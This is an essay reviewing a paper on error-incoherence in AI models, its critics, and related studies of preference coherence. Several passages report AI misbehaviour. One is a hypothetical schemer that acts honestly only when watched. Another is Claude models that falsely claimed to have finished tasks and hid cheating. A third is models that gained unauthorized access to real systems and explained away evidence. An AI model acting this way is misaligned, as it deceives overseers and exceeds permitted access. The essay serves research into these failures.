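In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argued that the rise with size could come from the measure itself. Their criticism applies to the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 results, where each attempt names a single letter. With the cross-entropy version, the error-incoherence of a set of questions is then approximately

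attempts that differ from the model's most common answer / attempts that miss the right answer

where the model's most common answer is worked out separately for each question. If that answer is right, every miss is also a departure from it, and the question scores about 1 however rarely the model misses. Graham and colleagues ran the paper's code on some invented answers. Eight right answers and one wrong one gave an error-incoherence of 1. Eight identical wrong answers and one right one gave 0.125.

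A larger model can therefore score higher while changing its answers less often. Suppose a small model is wrong on 70 of 100 attempts and departs from its most common answer on 40, while a large model is wrong on 30 and departs on 24. The score rises from 0.57 (40/70) to 0.8 (24/30).

Something like this seems to have happened. Graham and colleagues recalculated the results for the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions using four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On all four, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest. The same was true on GPQA. These results are compatible with the original finding, since variance can fall while its share of the error grows, but they show that the finding isn't evidence that larger models behave more erratically.

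Greater accuracy does not always raise error-incoherence, however. On the easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate and had lower error-incoherence, as occasional mistakes disappeared faster than consistent ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan et al., 2025) found that wrong answers a model repeats on every attempt were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, using a different measure. They asked each model each of 175 short questions 20 times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. They chose questions with one clear reading and either high stakes or an obviously good answer, because a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when the model has no preference. Depending on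 the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Their explanation may apply to some of the safety questions in the 2026 paper, where a model with no settled preference still had to choose an option. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose a neutral option in every comparison once researchers offered one. But their own questions are easy, and they turned reasoning off or kept it low for the models that have it. Their results therefore do not show whether newer models also make less consistent errors on tasks that need long reasoning.

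## What the results imply about advanced AI

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes misbehave unpredictably and cause something like industrial accidents. They think it less likely that such systems will consistently pursue a goal nobody trained them to have. They base this on their findings that errors become less consistent when models reason and act for longer, and that larger models are not reliably more consistent. The researchers expect most failures of more capable systems to be inconsistent, because people will give those systems longer and harder tasks.

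"The Hot Mess of AI" also concludes that work on reward hacking and goal misspecification becomes relatively more important if an advanced AI is more likely to be a hot mess than a perfect optimizer of the wrong goal. In both problems, the unwanted behaviour comes from what developers rewarded during training.

### Errors in the training objective

This recommendation depends on how the authors divide bias. Let m be a model's average result, t the result that the training objective rewards most, and y the result its developers want. Then

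m − y = (m − t) + (t − y)

Training moves m towards t, so the first gap and the variance should both shrink as models become more capable. But training does not affect the second gap, which is the error in the objective itself. Hägele and colleagues therefore worry that this error will come to dominate wherever developers specify the objective badly.

Suppose t − y is 0.1 and the model's average result matches the training objective, so its squared bias is 0.01. If its variance is 0.09, its error-incoherence is 0.9. If further training cuts the variance to 0.001, error-incoherence falls to about 0.09, and nearly all the remaining error comes from faithfully pursuing the wrong objective. The paper's own framework therefore implies that a capable model with a badly specified goal will fail very consistently. The paper's prediction about accidents applies only to goals that developers did not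 train for.

The experiments could not test this part of the argument. They scored models against answer keys and unit tests, and the authors believe the training objectives for these tasks were not meaningfully misspecified.

### The toy optimizer

The authors also wanted to know whether a model learns the right goal before or after it learns to pursue a goal effectively. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. The function has four variables:

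f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here b is the lowest point and A is a random matrix that determines how steeply the function rises in each direction. The researchers made it curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, like a long, narrow valley. Their optimizer uses steepest descent, moving straight downhill by a fixed distance of 0.005 at each step. They ran it for 4,096 steps from each of 20,000 random starting points, which produced about 80 million examples of a position and the correct next step.

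They wrote these examples as strings of digits and signs, and trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step one character at a time. To test a model, they ran it for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, adding each predicted step to the current position. A mistake therefore changes every later position.

The error is the squared distance between the final position and b, weighted so that steep directions count for more. It equals (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b), which is twice the value of the function. The error is all bias if the model ends at the same wrong point from every start, and all variance if its final positions scatter evenly around b.

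Bias and variance both fell as model size increased, but bias fell much faster. Error-incoherence rose during the run for models of every size. Smaller models eventually lost the correct path and stalled, and their error-incoherence levelled off at a lower value. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Variance means something different here than in the language model tests. The toy models always chose the most probable character, so a second run from the same starting point would be identical, and all the variance comes from differences between starting points. The larger models' remaining errors therefore depended more on where the models started, but this doesn't mean the models behaved more randomly.

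The hand-coded optimizer may also explain part of the trend. Its steps are all equally long, so it cannot stop exactly at the lowest point, b, and ends up stepping back and forth across it. The side it finishes on depends on where it started. Its small remaining error is therefore mostly variance, and a model that imitated it perfectly would also have high error-incoherence. How much this matters depends on how close the larger models came to imitating it perfectly.

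In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM made the more basic objection that the small models' bias shows they could not follow the path, and gives no reason to think they were aiming for a different point. RobertM concluded that the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems.

David Johnston, a commenter on the critique, defended the experiment as a test of the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. The claim is that training eventually gives a model a general ability to achieve things but determines its goals much less precisely. A model with the wrong goal would then know the best way to reach it, so it would usually fail in the same way. Johnston's example was a game-playing agent that learned to move right when its developers wanted it to collect a coin. If the claim is false, there is no reason to expect errors in new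 situations to be consistent. Johnston therefore counted the faster fall in bias as evidence that models learn the right target first, though he did not know how strong that evidence was.

The reasoning is sound, but this experiment is a poor test of it. Every training example showed the same optimizer heading for the same point, so the models had no plausible alternative goal to learn. Johnston wanted to test a claim about cases where the training data fit more than one goal, as in the coin game, where going right and collecting the coin called for the same behaviour during training.

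Sohl-Dickstein defended drawing conclusions from small systems. He pointed out that measured relations between a model's size and its error often hold from toy systems up to intelligent models, and he trusts them more than thought experiments. But those relations usually describe the same quantity as models grow. Applying the small-system result to advanced AI would require the meaning of "error" to change from missing the bottom of a valley to pursuing an unwanted goal.

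### Whether coherent optimizers are hard to build

"The Hot Mess of AI" also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its current state determines, perhaps with some randomness, what it does next. Systems that optimize one fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random has no chance of being one, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary.

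RobertM answered, in a reply generated by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems able to produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. Language models can still do both, because training is a directed search and not a random choice. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that developers have to work hard for almost every useful property. His argument then shows that coherent optimization takes effort, but not that it takes more effort than giving a model the right goal, and the prediction depends on which is harder.

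Another of the authors' arguments is that variance builds up during a run unless something corrects it, and that actions in the world are often irreversible. Bias can build up as well, however. Suppose each of T steps adds a consistent error μ and an independent random error with variance σ². After T steps, the squared bias is T²μ² and the variance is Tσ², so

error-incoherence = σ² / (σ² + Tμ²)

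If errors simply accumulated, longer runs would fail more consistently, unless the average error per step (μ) were zero. "The Hot Mess of AI" found the opposite, so its results need a further explanation, such as small random mistakes that send an agent down an entirely different path.

RobertM also objected that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. Another commenter argued that a system must stay coherent throughout a long chain of reasoning to solve new problems that way. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the companies are reducing total error, not trying to change the share that comes from variance. He is right about the measure, and on a single pass/fail test, training for success even raises error-incoherence. But a system that completes months of work with few failures must be able to direct a very large number of actions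 towards one goal, and it could use the same ability for a bad goal.

### Models that hide their goals

RobertM complained that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers". Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, saying that a schemer would consistently bring about a particular outcome its developers did not want, so its failures would count as bias.

That would be true once the schemer acted on its goal. But RobertM pointed out in a later comment that a schemer could look both friendly and incoherent while being tested. Suppose a model works honestly in every test and pursues its own goal only when it is confident that nobody is checking. Its measured errors would be ordinary mistakes, and the hidden goal would not add to its measured bias. High error-incoherence in tests is therefore not evidence against this kind of scheming.

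### What the authors changed

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the authors, conceded an overstatement about superintelligence. He apologized for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper, but still thought RobertM was wrong about the paper itself. RobertM had quoted the first version of the post at length, and comparing those quotations with the revised version shows how the team changed the four main points.

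| First version | Revised version |
|---|---|
| "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
| "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |
| "Unpredictability is still dangerous" | "Limitations of our framework" |

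The second change matters most because the experiments did not measure supercoherence. In the new fourth point, the authors acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They also now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

They changed the paper less. Its abstract still predicts industrial accidents, and its conclusion still describes the likely failures of advanced AI as ones "that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". That description goes beyond the evidence, which does not cover coherence within a single run.

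### Other measures of coherence

A year before *The Hot Mess of AI* appeared, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a kind of coherence much closer to the one in Sohl-Dickstein's survey. In *Utility Engineering*, they gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome each model preferred. They then checked whether each model's choices were consistent with one another. For example, a model that prefers x to y and y to z should not prefer z to x.

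Such cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, giving every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. These functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

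By these measures, preferences become more coherent with scale, which counts against the general form of the hot mess theory. These preference results are compatible with the findings on error incoherence, because they concern how consistent a model's answers are across different questions that have no correct answers.

Later studies make the finding look less secure. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes. As the versions improve, a coherent model should never choose them less often. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, with reasoning turned on, the smallest model passed this test in 58.2% of comparisons, the middle one in 74.3% and the largest in 58.6%. With reasoning off, all three did worse. The test is strict, since one small dip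 counts as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues also compared models that differed far more in ability, so coherence may rise at first and then level off.

Coherent choices may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found consistent preferences in seven models, then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the texts written for a highly valued one only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When both texts were for the same outcome but only one prompt urged the model to make an effort, judges preferred the text from that prompt 76.8% of the time. The models did respond to some consequences, since they wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful.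 *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also found that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context.

These studies weaken the case that current models have one stable set of values guiding everything they do, but they do not show that the models' failures are aimless.

### Purposeful behaviour within one run

Redwood Research's April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes failures that fit neither of the paper's two categories well. On difficult tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early, claimed to have finished, played down problems and sometimes cheated without making that clear. When the researcher asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not.

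Redwood Research interprets this as seeking apparent success, meaning that the models try to look as though they have done well. It thinks they do so mostly because of a "kludge of motivations" that worked in training, rather than one coherent goal, so many separate habits can push a model's behaviour in the same direction. It attributes these habits mainly to goal misspecification, in which training rewards the wrong things, on tasks that are hard to check. Redwood also warns that models might learn to seek apparent success over increasingly long periods, which could eventually lead them to take control from people. The account relies largely on one researcher's experience with unusually difficult tasks, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. But the paper's tests would tend to miss the behaviour, because they use tasks that are easy to check.

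In September 2026, Anthropic published more detailed evidence in an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises with fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

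In some respects these were industrial accidents. They began with a human mistake, and Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise when it became impossible, but another configuration error prevented this. It tried seven more times during the run.

Yet the models' actions were purposeful. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept working towards its assigned goal and explained away signs that it was dealing with real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed one decision with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said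 the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before. It abandoned that line of attack only when it was given an unambiguous statement that the system was real.

The model's own recent actions seem to have helped keep it doing what it was already doing. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that the model's behavior was highly coherent within a run, and that a long run could make a model more persistent as its own actions accumulate.

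Comparisons between runs are more mixed. In four runs of the same exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional target every time. In another incident, an internal research model stopped when it recognized a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, so the behaviour is rare overall. However, few of those transcripts would have given a model the same opportunity.

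Anthropic later simulated similar conditions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor Hägele and colleagues calculated error-incoherence for these runs. As a rough illustration, each model's runs can be treated as attempts at one pass/fail test, with any severely harmful action counting as a failure. Error-incoherence then equals the share of harmless runs: 0.18 for Mythos 5, 0.69 for Opus 5 and 0.67 for Mythos 5.1. By this measure, the newer models' harmful runs would look mostly like accidents, even if the model worked steadily towards its goal in every one. The rates may not apply outside the simulation, because Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings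 were simulated.

The incidents support the advice about research in "The Hot Mess of AI" more than its description of future failures. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to cross a test environment's boundaries more often than others. In a simulation based on a different company's security incident, none of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. The origin of the biased reasoning is less clear. Anthropic found milder forms of it in training, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.
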